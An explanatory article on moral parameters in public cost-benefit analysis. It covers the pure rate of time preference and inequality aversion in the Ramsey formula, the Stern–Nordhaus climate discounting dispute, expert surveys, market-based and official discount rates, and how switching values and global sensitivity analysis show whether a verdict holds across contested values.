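# Making decisions that hold across a range of contested moral parameters

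## What moral parameters are and why verdicts depend on them

Governments and charities often choose between options by adding up costs and benefits. To do this, they need a common scale, which depends partly on moral parameters. A *moral parameter* is a number in an evaluation that expresses a value judgement and that evidence alone cannot settle. One example is whether a benefit to people alive in 2120 counts as much as the same benefit today, or only a fraction as much. Another is how much a hen's suffering counts relative to a human's, if it counts at all.

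An empirical unknown is a different kind of number from a moral parameter. Nobody knows exactly how much the planet will warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles, but observation and better models can narrow the range, and two scientists who disagree about it can usually say what would prove one of them wrong. People who agree on all such facts may still disagree about how much a death in 2120 should matter to a government today.

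Many numbers in everyday use mix the two kinds. The best-studied case is the *social discount rate*, the yearly rate at which a public evaluation reduces the value of future costs and benefits. The rate compounds, so over long periods it can outweigh everything else in the calculation. A benefit of 100 units that arrives in 100 years is worth about 37 units today at a rate of 1% (100/1.01¹⁰⁰), but only about 0.1 at 7% (100/1.07¹⁰⁰). The choice between these rates changes the benefit's present value by a factor of more than 300.

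### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually take the discount rate apart with a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

discount rate = ρ + ηg

The symbol ρ (rho) is the *pure rate of time preference*, the part of the discount rate that gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. If ρ is zero, a given amount of welfare counts the same in every century. The symbol η (eta) measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) classes ρ and η as normative and g as a very uncertain empirical forecast.

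The product ηg is there because future people will probably be richer. If consumption grows at 2% a year, it rises about sevenfold in a century. An extra unit of consumption then adds about a seventh as much welfare as it does now if η = 1, and about a fiftieth if η = 2. Growth therefore lowers the value of extra consumption by roughly ηg a year, and that value falls by a further ρ a year if the evaluator also gives welfare less weight simply because it comes later. On this account, a project that gives up consumption now for consumption later raises total welfare only if it returns more than ρ + ηg a year.

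### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 the British government published a review of the economics of climate change by Nicholas Stern, the head of its economic service. Stern set ρ at 0.1% a year because he held that only the chance of human extinction justifies discounting later welfare. He set η at 1. With these values, he estimated that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of world output every year, now and forever, and perhaps 20%. He called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions.

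Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that this conclusion came from the discounting rather than new science. He had built DICE, an integrated assessment model (a computer model that combines the economy and the climate to compare climate policies). In DICE, ρ started at 3% and fell to about 1% over 300 years. The best policy in the model was what he called a ramp, which cut emissions by 6% at first and by 25% in 2100, with a carbon price that started low and rose as the world got richer.

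He ran DICE a second time with Stern's ρ and everything else unchanged, and a third time with Stern's ρ and a higher η. The prices below are for 2005, per ton of carbon. A ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide. The discount rates come from the Ramsey formula with growth at 2%, which only approximates what happens inside the model.

| Run | ρ | η | Discount rate at 2% growth | Best carbon price |
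|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE | 3% | 1 | 5% | $17.12 |
| Stern's ρ only | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $159 |
| Stern's ρ, higher η | 0.1% | 2.25 | 4.6% | $19.55 |

Changing ρ alone multiplied the carbon price by nine and raised the optimal emissions cut to 50% by 2015. Stern's price was higher still, at $311 per ton of carbon. Nordhaus could not identify the source of the remaining gap because he and Stern used different models.

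In the third run, ρ stayed close to zero, but a higher η brought the price almost back to where it began. The policy depended on the pair of values, and an analyst who varies only ρ will miss that. Nordhaus blamed the near-zero discount rate in his 2006 abstract, but in the journal version, *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he blamed that rate together with a specific utility function, meaning a specific η.

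The main moral argument for ρ = 0 is impartiality. The philosopher Greaves writes in *Discounting for climate change* that the value of curing someone's headache can hardly depend on which year it is. Nordhaus objected by applying Stern's values to a hypothetical case in which scientists find a flaw in the climate that would cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. Stern's discounting would justify spending 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove the flaw now. Nordhaus thought this absurd, especially because the beneficiaries would be far richer than those who pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow had earlier objected that, on some plausible-looking assumptions, ρ = 0 obliges the living to save more than two thirds of their income. Defenders of a zero rate reply that a higher η, or faster technical progress, reduces the required saving. They add that future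 welfare can be just as valuable as ours without our having a duty to maximise the total.

Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, also attacked Stern on ethical grounds. They argued that he had ignored agent-relative ethics, which holds that what we owe other people depends on our relationship to them. This view allows a parent to put their own child before a stranger and, by extension, allows the living to put themselves and their children before people who will live centuries from now. The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus therefore involved ethical arguments on both sides.

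### Whether market data can fix the numbers

Nordhaus chose his ρ so that the model would reproduce actual interest rates and saving. This procedure doesn't settle ρ empirically, because the formula has two moral parameters and only one market return to match. With a return on capital of 5% and growth of 2%, ρ = 3% and η = 1 fit the data as well as ρ = 0 and η = 2.5. The two pairs give the same discount rate only while growth stays at 2%. If growth slowed to 0.5%, the first pair would give a rate of 3.5% and the second 1.25%.

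There is also more than one market return. In the blog post *Sensitivity analysis*, the economist Quiggin used the interest rate on safe government bonds, about 2% after inflation. With growth at 2% and η at 1, that rate implies a ρ of about zero, so he concluded that Stern's value matched the market better than the values Stern's critics used. Nordhaus's 3% is based on the return to capital, which is higher.

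Even if economists agreed on exactly how impatient today's savers are, a government would still have to decide whether to treat future generations as those savers do. Greaves describes the case for doing so as an appeal to democracy, since the public has shown how it trades present against future consumption and its government should follow. This is a respectable argument, but a moral and political one. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, trace decades of controversy over discounting to the split between economists who rely on markets and those who start from ethics. They find both approaches open to criticism and doubt that anyone can resolve the ethical disagreements unequivocally. They also warn that small changes in the ethical parameters can have an enormous effect on how long-run projects are evaluated.

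### Species weights, inequality aversion and the critical level

Discounting has the largest literature, but the same difficulty arises wherever an evaluation compares different lives.

A *species weight* sets how much an animal's welfare counts relative to a human's. Evidence about nerves and behaviour bears on it, as do estimates of the animal's welfare range (the difference between the best and worst states it can be in at a time, usually relative to a human's). Someone still has to decide which of an animal's features should count, and how much. Leaving animals out is also a decision, because in practice it gives them a weight of zero. Greaves points out that the standard models of discounting count only what people consume, and so ignore whatever moral importance other species have.

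*Inequality aversion* is η again, applied to rich and poor people living at the same time. If one person consumes ten times as much as another, an extra pound is worth ten times as much to the poorer one when η = 1, and a hundred times as much when η = 2. In climate policy, a higher η therefore lowers the value of protecting future people who will be richer than we are, but raises the value of protecting poor people, on whom much of the damage will fall. Most discounting models show only the first effect, because they treat everyone alive at a given time as equally well off.

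The *critical level* is the level of lifetime welfare above which adding a life counts as good. The term comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose a policy leads to a million extra lives at level 10, on a scale where zero marks a life no better for the person than no life at all. Each life adds 10 to the total if the critical level is 0 but subtracts 5 if it is 15, so raising the critical level from 0 to 15 makes the same policy look harmful instead of excellent.

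### Why choosing a moral theory leaves the numbers open

Someone who has settled on a moral theory might expect these numbers to follow from it. Mostly they do not. Consider welfarist utilitarianism, the view that only welfare has value and that a larger total is better. The version in standard use among economists who work on discounting is, in Greaves's notation,

V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

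Here V is the overall value of a course of events. For each time t, the formula multiplies the welfare u that a person gets from consumption c(t) by the number of people N(t) and by a factor Δ(t) for how much welfare at that time counts, then adds up the results over all times. The formula allows ρ to be zero, in which case Δ(t) equals 1 throughout, or positive, in which case Δ(t) shrinks year by year.

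A strict utilitarian will say that impartiality requires Δ(t) = 1, but utilitarianism does not determine the shape of u, which is where η comes from. A French government report of 2005 used ρ = 0, η = 2 and growth of 2%, which gives a discount rate of 4%. Stern used ρ = 0.1%, η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives 1.4%. The two nearly agreed on impartiality between generations, yet the French rate was nearly three times Stern's. Growth forecasts explain only part of the gap, since the French ρ and η would still give 2.6% with Stern's growth figure.

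The claim that welfare is the only thing of value also doesn't settle how a hen's welfare compares with a human's, or what the critical level is. Applying the formula to populations of different sizes amounts to choosing a critical level of zero, and Greaves notes that the discounting literature avoids this choice by treating population size as given. Moving to another theory tends to add more parameters. Prioritarians, for example, hold that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone badly off, so they have to specify how much more.

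### Looking for conclusions that survive the disagreement

An analyst who cannot settle a moral parameter can still ask how much of the decision depends on it. To find out, they collect the values that the parties to the dispute defend, work out which option is better under each one, and see which conclusions hold under all of them. These values form the *range*. A *robust verdict* is a ranking of two options that is the same for every value in the range. A *split verdict* is a ranking that changes within the range.

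Suppose a flood barrier costs 10 units now and prevents 100 units of damage, and the parties defend discount rates from 1% to 7%. If the flood would come in 10 years, the prevented damage is worth about 91 units today at 1% and about 51 at 7%. The barrier is worth building at every rate in that range, so the parties don't need to agree on one. If the flood would come in 100 years, the prevented damage is worth about 37 units today at 1% and about 0.1 at 7%, so the barrier is worth building at the lowest rate but not at the highest.

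The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus included both kinds of verdict. Nordhaus wrote that Stern's results were "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size", and his own standard model run included a carbon price and emissions cuts from the start. Some carbon price was better than none under either man's values, but the verdict on how high it should be was split. Quiggin, whose post treats the responses to Stern as a sensitivity analysis in themselves, overlooks this agreement when he writes that a ρ of 3% means leaving the problem to future generations. The agreement covered only two economists working with similar kinds of model, though, and it might not have held across a wider range of moral views.

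Varying the number did not reconcile the two camps either. According to a review of *The Global Deal*, Stern's later book, he and his team released a sensitivity analysis almost immediately, but critics kept objecting to the 0.1% on efficiency grounds while he defended it on ethical grounds.

Planners say that decisions of this sort are made under *deep uncertainty*, which means that the parties do not know or do not agree on the model, the probabilities or how to value outcomes. Much of the work on deep uncertainty concerns models and forecasts, although the usual definition also covers how to value outcomes. DeCanio and his co-authors also started with models, analysing six rival climate models. In their 2022 paper they added seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, and argued against picking any single one. Part of their reason is that a planner who acts for a whole society may face normative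 disagreement within it, and so can be unsure which ρ to use even if every citizen is certain.

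## Choosing which parameters to vary and how far

The analyst first lists the numbers in the evaluation and sorts them into value judgements and forecasts. Numbers that combine the two, such as the discount rate, need to be split before sorting. Different pairs of ρ and η can give the same discount rate under one growth forecast but different rates under another, so the analyst should vary ρ and η as moral parameters and give growth its own range as a forecast.

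Even ρ often includes a forecast. Stern's 0.1% was an allowance for the chance of human extinction. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) reports comments from both professions. One economist put ρ at about 0.2% for catastrophic risk, and one philosopher thought it reasonable to include existential risk in the discount rate because climate policy is so complex to evaluate. This causes trouble when an analysis varies ρ over a range, because two people who both think that every generation counts equally may give different values only because one of them worries more about nuclear war. If the model has a separate parameter for the yearly chance of extinction, ρ reflects only the moral disagreement.

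η has several meanings at once. It can express aversion to inequality between generations, aversion to inequality among people alive today, or aversion to risk. When growth is uncertain, economists often extend the Ramsey formula to

discount rate = ρ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

where σ measures how much consumption growth varies from year to year. The last term lowers the rate because a cautious society saves more when it cannot be sure of getting richer. With growth at 2% and σ at 3.6%, raising η from 1 to 2 adds 2 percentage points through growth and takes away about a quarter of a point through caution. An analyst who meant to vary only the attitude to inequality has changed the attitude to risk as well, and should either say so or use a model that keeps the two apart.

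Economists' worries about the environment also influence the discount rates they recommend. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed economists and found that those who mentioned environmental scarcity recommended rates nearly a percentage point lower. But if clean rivers become scarcer relative to manufactured goods, their value rises over time, and the analyst can count that rise among the benefits.

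### Parameters that go together

After splitting the numbers, running every combination of low and high values for each parameter can produce results outside the range anyone recommends. In the economists' survey, answers for ρ ran from 0 to 8% and answers for η from 0 to 5. With growth at 2%, the extreme combinations give discount rates of 0 and 18% (8 + 5 × 2), although no respondent recommended more than 10%. The 18% rate may combine ρ from one respondent with η from another, both of whom would reject the result.

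Taking the median of each parameter separately can also mislead. The economists' median answers were 0.5% for ρ, 1 for η and 1.6% for growth, which together give a rate of 2.1%. When Drupp and colleagues applied the formula to each respondent's own three answers, the median rate was 3%.

The way researchers summarise experts' parameter values can change policy substantially. Nesje and his colleagues took values for both ρ and η from ten philosophers and put them into an updated version of the DICE climate model. The separate medians were ρ = 0.075% and η = 1.25, a pair that none of the philosophers held. With that pair, the *social cost of carbon* (the estimated present value of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide) was $219 in 2020. The team also ran the model with each philosopher's own pair and took the median of the resulting policies. That median matched the views of three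 philosophers who had chosen ρ = 0 and η = 2, and it put the cost at $112, about half as much. Their lower ρ alone would have raised the cost, but their higher η more than offset this.

It is safer to run the pairs of values that people actually defend, which keeps each position intact. An analyst can add other combinations if somebody could plausibly hold them. Views about method also correlate with views about the discount rate. Drupp and his co-authors estimate that an economist who relied entirely on market returns would recommend a rate about 2 percentage points higher than one who relied entirely on ethics.

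### Disagreements that no number captures

Some of the dispute is about whether to add up costs and benefits at all. Of the 29 philosophers who took part in the survey, 28 wrote comments but only 15 gave numbers. Several objected to the framework, in which a large enough gain to some people can outweigh any harm to others. A person who believes that future people have a right not to lose their homes to the sea cannot express that belief by lowering ρ, because however low ρ is, a large enough benefit elsewhere will still outweigh the flood.

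One philosopher tried to express such a view through η, with a value of 0 for wrongful harm to future generations and 1.5 for everything else. The analysis then needs two values of η and a decision about which harms are wrongful. A constraint often works better. One economist proposed physical limits on development, for reasons of justice, with the usual optimisation only within those limits. Others suggested a rule that well-being must never decline from one generation to the next. An analyst can run the comparison once with the constraint and once without it. The first run excludes options that breach the constraint, whatever the discount rate, and the difference between the runs shows how much depends on accepting the constraint.

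Another economist wanted to show policymakers the feasible paths of consumption, temperature and income distribution and let them choose. That would keep information that is lost in a single total, such as who is poor at each date. A conclusion that holds for every value of ρ and η is robust only among people who accept adding up welfare into a single total, and the analyst should say so.

### The expert surveys on discounting

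After choosing the parameters, an analyst needs bounds for them. These can come from expert surveys, market rates, official guidance, percentiles of a model's output, axioms, or deliberation with the people affected. For discounting, expert surveys are the most detailed source.

In 2014, Drupp and his co-authors wrote to 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. They asked each to imagine advising an international organisation on projects with consequences for later generations. The respondents gave long-term global values for growth, ρ, η and the risk-free interest rate, and said how much weight ethics should have relative to market returns. They then recommended a discount rate and gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending.

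These questions revealed more than an earlier survey by the economist Martin Weitzman, who asked over 2,000 economists for a single interest rate suited to climate projects but didn't ask for their reasons. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%. Nesje and his co-authors later put Drupp's questions to philosophers, in 2016 and 2017, and explained some of the economic terms.

| | Economists | Philosophers |
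|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 627 | 46 |
| Gave any numbers | 185 | 15 |
| Gave a preferred discount rate | 181 | 11 |
| Preferred rate, mean | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Preferred rate, median | 2% | 2.4% |
| Lowest acceptable rate, median | 1% | 1% |
| Highest acceptable rate, median | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| ρ, median | 0.5% | 0% |
| η, median | 1 | 1.25 |
| Acceptable ranges that include 2% | 77% | 10 of 11 |

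Nesje and his co-authors describe the striking match between the professions as strong support for 2%, but on the philosophers' side it rests on ten of the 46 people contacted. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups' preferred rates, but with only 11 philosophers, the test could hardly have detected any but a very large difference. The philosophers who declined to give a rate may also be the ones who object most to discounting. The survey is good evidence that philosophers willing to name a rate can accept 2%, but weak evidence about philosophers in general.

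The economists' sample is much larger, and a later check on people who had not replied found no consistent bias. Still, it probably under-represents researchers from developing countries, as Drupp and his co-authors acknowledge. One could also ask why economists' moral opinions should set the bounds, since economists have no special training in ethics. The team answers that specialists have thought about these problems for far longer than most people, and that governments consult them anyway. That is a good reason to include their values, but it does not show that a value outside their answers is unreasonable.

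The survey asked for rates to apply to benefits already adjusted for risk. If a project's benefits rise and fall with the wider economy and the analyst enters only their expected size, the rate needs an added risk premium, so a range of 1% to 3% taken straight from the survey would be too low.

### Overlapping ranges and average preferences

The range of values an expert would accept contains information that their preferred value does not. Suppose three experts prefer rates of 1%, 2% and 6%. The first would accept anything from 0 to 2%, the second from 1% to 2.5%, and the third from 4% to 8%. None of them would accept the average of their preferred rates, 3%, but two would accept 2%. Comparing the ranges shows which rates people could agree to use, while averaging can produce a rate that nobody accepts.

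More of the economists found 2% acceptable than any other rate. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58% of them, and 4.5%, a long-run rate that Nordhaus used in 2008, to 31%. Drupp and his co-authors also report that 92% would be comfortable with at least one rate between 1% and 3%, though not necessarily with every rate in that interval. The 92% includes any economist who accepts 0% to 1%, for whom only 1% falls in the interval, and any who accepts 3% to 6%, for whom only 3% does.

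The overlap between the rates that different parties accept is useful to someone who has to settle on one rate. A range for testing verdicts also has to include values that only some of the parties accept, because the purpose is to find out whether the decision holds despite their disagreement. An analyst who tested only 1% to 3% would leave out both zero and 4.5%, and so might call a verdict robust even though Nordhaus would have rejected it.

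### Market rates and the dispute over the EPA's method

The case for market rates begins with the government's option to invest the money instead. Suppose a project costs £100 now and pays £500 in 50 years. At a discount rate of 2%, the payment is worth about £186 today, so the project passes. But if the government could invest the £100 at 5%, it would have about £1,150 after 50 years, more than twice what the project pays. On this view, approving the project leaves the people it is meant to help worse off than investing the money for them would.

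Millner and Heal set out the conditions under which the argument works best. In their model, everyone can trade every good for delivery at any date and in any eventuality. People borrow and lend until their willingness to swap consumption now for consumption later equals the market rate. That rate then matches everyone's trade-off, however much their tastes differ, and also equals the return on private investment, so nobody has to decide whose impatience should count.

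The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took its discount rates from markets when it revised its social cost of carbon in 2022. It fitted a simple model of consumers' preferences to past interest rates on ten-year government bonds, then extended the model hundreds of years ahead, varying the rate with projected growth. The rate started at 2%, and the central estimate was $190 a tonne. This gave values for ρ and η without any explicit judgement about what present people owe to future ones.

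*Discounting the Distant Future* (Heal, Kaufman and Millner, 2023) criticizes both the data and the principle behind the EPA's discount rates. Active securities markets reach a few decades ahead at most, but carbon dioxide does damage for centuries. People also tend to be more impatient about the near future than the distant future, so a short-term rate may be too high when applied over centuries. And when most long-dated markets do not exist, infinitely many models of people's preferences fit the same prices. The EPA used only safe government bonds to choose among these models, and the kind it chose is bad at explaining the prices of riskier assets.

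The objections of principle would remain even with perfect data. Market prices reflect the preferences of people who trade today, which excludes anyone born in 2100. The investment argument also assumes that someone will invest the £100 and hand over the £1,150. Economists call this kind of reasoning a potential compensation test, which a project passes if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Heal and his co-authors find it hard to believe that anyone will compensate the victims of climate damage in the far future.

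This weakens the investment argument but does not refute it. If a public project displaces private investment, the analyst can count the loss as a cost of the project. American guidance already allows for this by putting a higher price on displaced capital. One philosopher in the survey likewise wrote that the discount rate is the wrong place to handle the opportunity cost of capital. Counting the loss as a cost lets the analyst set the moral parameter on moral grounds.

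Heal and his co-authors concede that agencies have a practical reason to prefer market data, because a number from the bond market is easier to defend in a lawsuit than one from moral philosophy. However, only 5% of the surveyed economists gave all the weight to market returns, while 14% gave all of it to ethics and about 80% wanted both.

Market data do not yield a narrow range either, because the bounds depend heavily on which asset and which years the analyst picks. Drupp and his co-authors cite worldwide inflation-adjusted returns on government debt. From 1900 to 2016, bonds returned about 1.8% a year and short-term bills about 0.8%, but from 2000 onward bonds returned 4.8% a year and bills lost 0.5%.

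Most of the surveyed experts would accept the EPA's starting rate. The dispute matters more for how wide the range should be and for what happens in later centuries. The EPA published results for three discount rates, all based on market data. Heal and his co-authors would instead have built the range from the survey answers on ethical parameters, so that it reflected the moral disagreement.

### Official guidance

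Government guidance has legal authority, is easy to cite, and lets officials compare projects on the same terms. But it can change with a new review or a new government, which weakens it as a source of bounds. According to the University of York (2026), the British government cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% after a review by the university. The Treasury then updated *The Green Book* (HM Treasury, 2013), its manual for appraising public spending, in October 2026 to reflect its new approach to discounting.

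US rules from 2003 directed agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced these with a rate of 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects in the second half of the next century. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, an account by one of the experts who reviewed the draft, reports that most of the reviewers thought fundamental parts of the discounting change were ill-advised. President Trump restored the 2003 rules in January 2025. The EPA then removed a link to the 2% guidance from its COBRA tool, according to the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

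The White House office that reviews regulations (OIRA) now uses a 7% discount rate to convert the costs and savings of rules to 2024 values. Its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* argues that this favours neither costs nor savings, because either can come first. But a high rate does put climate benefits at a disadvantage, because they mostly come long after the costs. When the first Trump administration recalculated the social cost of carbon, raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cut it by a factor of seven.

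An analyst who took the range of discount rates from federal guidance would have left out 7% in 2024 and included it a year later, although the claims of future people had not changed. Official rates belong in the range because somebody with authority holds them, but an analyst should not exclude a rate only because official guidance omits it.

### Percentiles and axioms

Some analysts take the range from a model, for example by running a simulation thousands of times and keeping the middle 90% of the results. Researchers who estimate animals' welfare ranges often report them this way. The method is easy to repeat, and it sensibly excludes freak results for a physical quantity, but for a moral parameter it may exclude a view that a minority holds for good reasons. The range also reflects only the theories the modeller included. If every version of the model assumes that only pleasure and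 pain matter, even its widest range will be too narrow for someone who also values autonomy.

An axiom, by contrast, is a general principle that the evaluation must satisfy, and it can rule out values however popular they are. For example, if the time at which people live makes no moral difference, ρ must be zero. Ramsey held this view and blamed discounting on a weak imagination, although he admitted that his model then called for far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

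Attractive principles conflict here. Suppose a policy would raise welfare by one unit a year forever. With ρ at 0.1%, the gains are worth about 1,000 units today. With ρ at zero, they have no limit, so the present generation would have to accept any loss to secure them, even if the yearly gain were far smaller. Arrow concluded that no generation should have to make such sacrifices, and that ρ should therefore be above zero. The economist Peter Diamond showed a more basic conflict in 1965. Roughly, no ranking of endless futures can both treat all generations equally and count it as an improvement whenever some generation gains and none loses.

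An axiom gives a clear reason for a bound, but the other side usually rejects it. It can settle the range only if all the parties accept it. Otherwise the analyst should include both ρ = 0 and ρ > 0, treating them as the conclusions of two rival principles.

### Deliberation with affected people

None of these sources involves the people who will live with the decision. *How to build a campfire?* (Van Uffelen, ten Caat and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to include them, which the team tried in a Utrecht neighbourhood that was planning to change how it heats its homes. The team first identified the questions of justice at stake, then held a modelling workshop with the main local parties and explored residents' values more widely. After building an energy model, it brought the local parties together again to discuss the results and question their own assumptions. The team reports that the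 process helped participants consider justice and technical matters together, though it was tried in only one neighbourhood.

The process did not set numerical bounds but could easily be adapted to do so. Participants could propose values for a moral parameter, explain them, and hear from people who disagree. Some economists in Drupp's survey also wanted more participation in decisions about discounting.

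Deliberation carries two risks. The team warns of "participation washing", where officials treat a decision as legitimate merely because they consulted people. What a group accepts may still be wrong, since its members can be misinformed or can be protecting their own interests. Deliberation can also leave out some of those affected, because future people cannot attend a workshop on the discount rate and animals cannot attend one on species weights. Van Uffelen and her co-authors make the researchers responsible for raising the concerns of absent people and other species. An analyst setting ranges can therefore use deliberation to add values and improve the reasons for them, but should not drop a value simply because no participant held it.

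### Checking the bounds

Zero needs separate attention because it is often a popular value and can determine the result by itself. For ρ it was the most common answer in both surveys, given by about a quarter of the economists and almost two thirds of the philosophers, so a range that starts at 0.5% leaves out a large group. If the model runs indefinitely, including zero can produce the unlimited totals that worried Arrow. A separate allowance for extinction, or a stated end date, prevents this. For a species weight, zero means that the animal does not count. Any measure that burdens people and benefits only animals will then fail at the bottom of the range, whatever the facts. If a party to the decision holds that view, the analyst should include zero but also show the results for weights above it, so that readers can see how much the result depends on zero.

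Each bound also needs a stated reason, preferably one that people who hold that value would give themselves. For ρ, an analyst might choose 0 because it treats generations impartially and 3% because Nordhaus used it to match market returns. The highest answer in the economists' survey was 8%, which gives welfare a century from now about 1/2,200 of the weight of welfare today. The analyst may well be right to exclude 8%, but should report the exclusion and explain it. Varying the rate by one point either way is not justification enough, because the bounds then depend on the starting value instead of on what people believe.

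Finally, the analyst should fix the bounds before seeing the results. Suppose a project is worth doing at any discount rate below 2.8%. The verdict is robust over a range of 1% to 2.5% but split over a range of 1% to 3%. Both ranges look reasonable, so a reader cannot tell whether the analyst, or a client with a stake in the answer, chose the upper bound to get the verdict. A dated note of the range and the reasons for it, written before the first run, removes most of that doubt. If someone later points out a serious view outside the range, the analyst can widen the range to include it and report the results for both ranges.

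## Using sensitivity analysis to find where the verdict flips

The *switching value* of a parameter is the value at which the better option changes. For a project that is worth doing at any discount rate below 2.8%, the switching value of the discount rate is 2.8%. An analyst can calculate this before anyone has agreed on a range for the parameter. The calculation is a simple form of *sensitivity analysis*, which Quiggin describes as varying the parameters that seem crucial and seeing what happens. He adds that if the results change a lot, the parameter deserves a closer look. Someone choosing between options mainly needs to know whether the change reverses their ranking.

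### Solving for the switching value

The analyst writes the value of each option as a function of the parameter, finds the point where the two values are equal, and checks whether that point lies inside the range. Suppose a government can pay 100 now for a benefit of 500 in 40 years, or keep the money. At a discount rate of r, the project's net value is

500/(1 + r)⁴⁰ − 100

Keeping the money has a net value of zero, so the options tie when (1 + r)⁴⁰ = 5. Solving for r gives a switching rate of about 4.1%.

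| Discount rate | Value today of the 500 | Net value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 336 | +236 |
| 2% | 226 | +126 |
| 3% | 153 | +53 |
| 4% | 104 | +4 |
| 5% | 71 | −29 |
| 7% | 33 | −67 |

The verdict holds across the range from 1% to 3% but flips within the range from 1% to 7%. Someone who favours 2% could be wrong by two percentage points without making the wrong choice. Someone who favours 4% has almost no margin, and a 5% cost overrun would reverse the verdict.

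Under the Ramsey formula, the options tie whenever ρ + ηg = 4.1%, so many pairs of the moral parameters ρ and η produce a tie. With growth at 2%, that happens at ρ = 2.1% if η is 1, but at ρ = 0.1% if η is 2. The project passes with Stern's values, which give a rate of 2.1%, and fails with those in Nordhaus's standard run, which give 5%. A person who holds ρ = 0 and η = 2 gets 4% and should narrowly accept the project, but if growth turned out to be 2.1%, the rate would be 4.2% and they should reject it. For that person, the verdict depends on the growth forecast, so more argument about ethics would not help much.

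Some decisions have more than one switching value. Suppose a mine costs 100 to open, earns 460 after 30 years and costs 440 to clean up after 60. At a discount rate of zero, the clean-up cost outweighs the profit, and the mine loses 80. At 7%, the clean-up cost shrinks to almost nothing, but the earnings no longer cover the cost of opening, and the mine loses 47. Between about 1% and 4%, the mine is worth opening. An analyst who tested only 0 and 7% would get the same verdict both times and wrongly call it robust.

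Large models rarely allow an exact solution, so the analyst can run the model at many values across the range, look for neighbouring values that give different rankings, and test values between them until the switching value is precise enough.

### Varying one parameter at a time

A common way to test a model with many inputs is to set them all to their central values, then move each one to its highest and lowest values while holding the others fixed. The results are easy to interpret because any change must come from the input that moved. But this method can miss a flip in the verdict that occurs only when two inputs move together.

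With ρ at 1%, η at 1 and growth at 1%, the discount rate for the same project is 2%. Raising only η to 2 or only growth to 2% gives a rate of 3%, and the project passes either way. Raising both gives 5% (1% + 2 × 2%), and the project fails. Adding the two separate increases would have given 4%, at which the project would just pass. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, where the joint effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects. It occurs here because the formula multiplies η by growth.

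Varying one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a cube whose sides are the ranges of three inputs. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie within a sphere that touches the faces and fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, and the method tests nothing outside it.

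This is less of a problem for an analysis of moral parameters alone. With only ρ and η, the equivalent circle covers 79% of the square, and nobody holds the positions at some of the corners. However, ρ and η are usually part of a model with dozens of empirical inputs, any of which may interact with them.

Modellers keep moving one input at a time partly because the results are easier to interpret. Saltelli and his co-authors add that moving many inputs together is more likely to crash a model, and that an honest analysis can produce an awkwardly wide range of results. A client who commissions a cost-benefit analysis may not want to hear that the project could bring either a large gain or a large loss.

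### Sobol indices

A *global* sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and then works out how much each one contributed. The best-known methods divide up the variance of the result, which measures how widely it spreads around its average. They use *Sobol indices*, which take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a result Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = V[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / V[Y]

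To calculate the first-order index of an input Xᵢ, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at one value and averages the result over all the other inputs, then does the same for every other value of Xᵢ. The variance of these averages, divided by the total variance, is the share of the variance due to Xᵢ on its own. If the inputs are independent, first-order indices that add up to 1 mean there are no interactions, and the lower the sum, the more the interactions matter.

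A second formula, the total-order index, includes those interactions:

Tᵢ = E[V(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / V[Y]

Here X₋ᵢ stands for every input except Xᵢ. The analyst fixes those other inputs, measures the variance that Xᵢ still causes, and averages this variance over the other inputs' possible values. An input with a low first-order index and a high total-order index matters mainly in combination with other inputs.

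Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, applied global sensitivity methods to a 2007 version of DICE. They began with eight empirical inputs that Nordhaus had selected as the main sources of uncertainty, and used his probability distributions. Interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for about 42% of the variance in the social cost of carbon and about 61% of the variance in emissions in 2105. Nordhaus had ranked the eight inputs by varying them one at a time, which could not reveal these interactions.

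The team then varied all 51 inputs, including ρ and η, in 10,000 runs. It ranked them with a different measure, which compares the whole distribution of a result before and after fixing an input. For the social cost of carbon, η ranked fourth and ρ ninth.

That ranking seems to conflict with Nordhaus's experiment on an earlier version of DICE, in which changing only ρ to Stern's value multiplied the carbon price by nine. The difference arises mostly because Anderson and colleagues varied every input only within 10% of its standard value.

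Varying ρ by 10% either side of 1.5% gave a range of 1.35% to 1.65%, and the widest test, at 20% either side, ran only from 1.2% to 1.8%. Both ranges leave out Stern's 0.1% and zero, the most common answer in the expert surveys. The ranking therefore shows the effect of small adjustments to ρ, but not how much the moral disagreement about its value matters.

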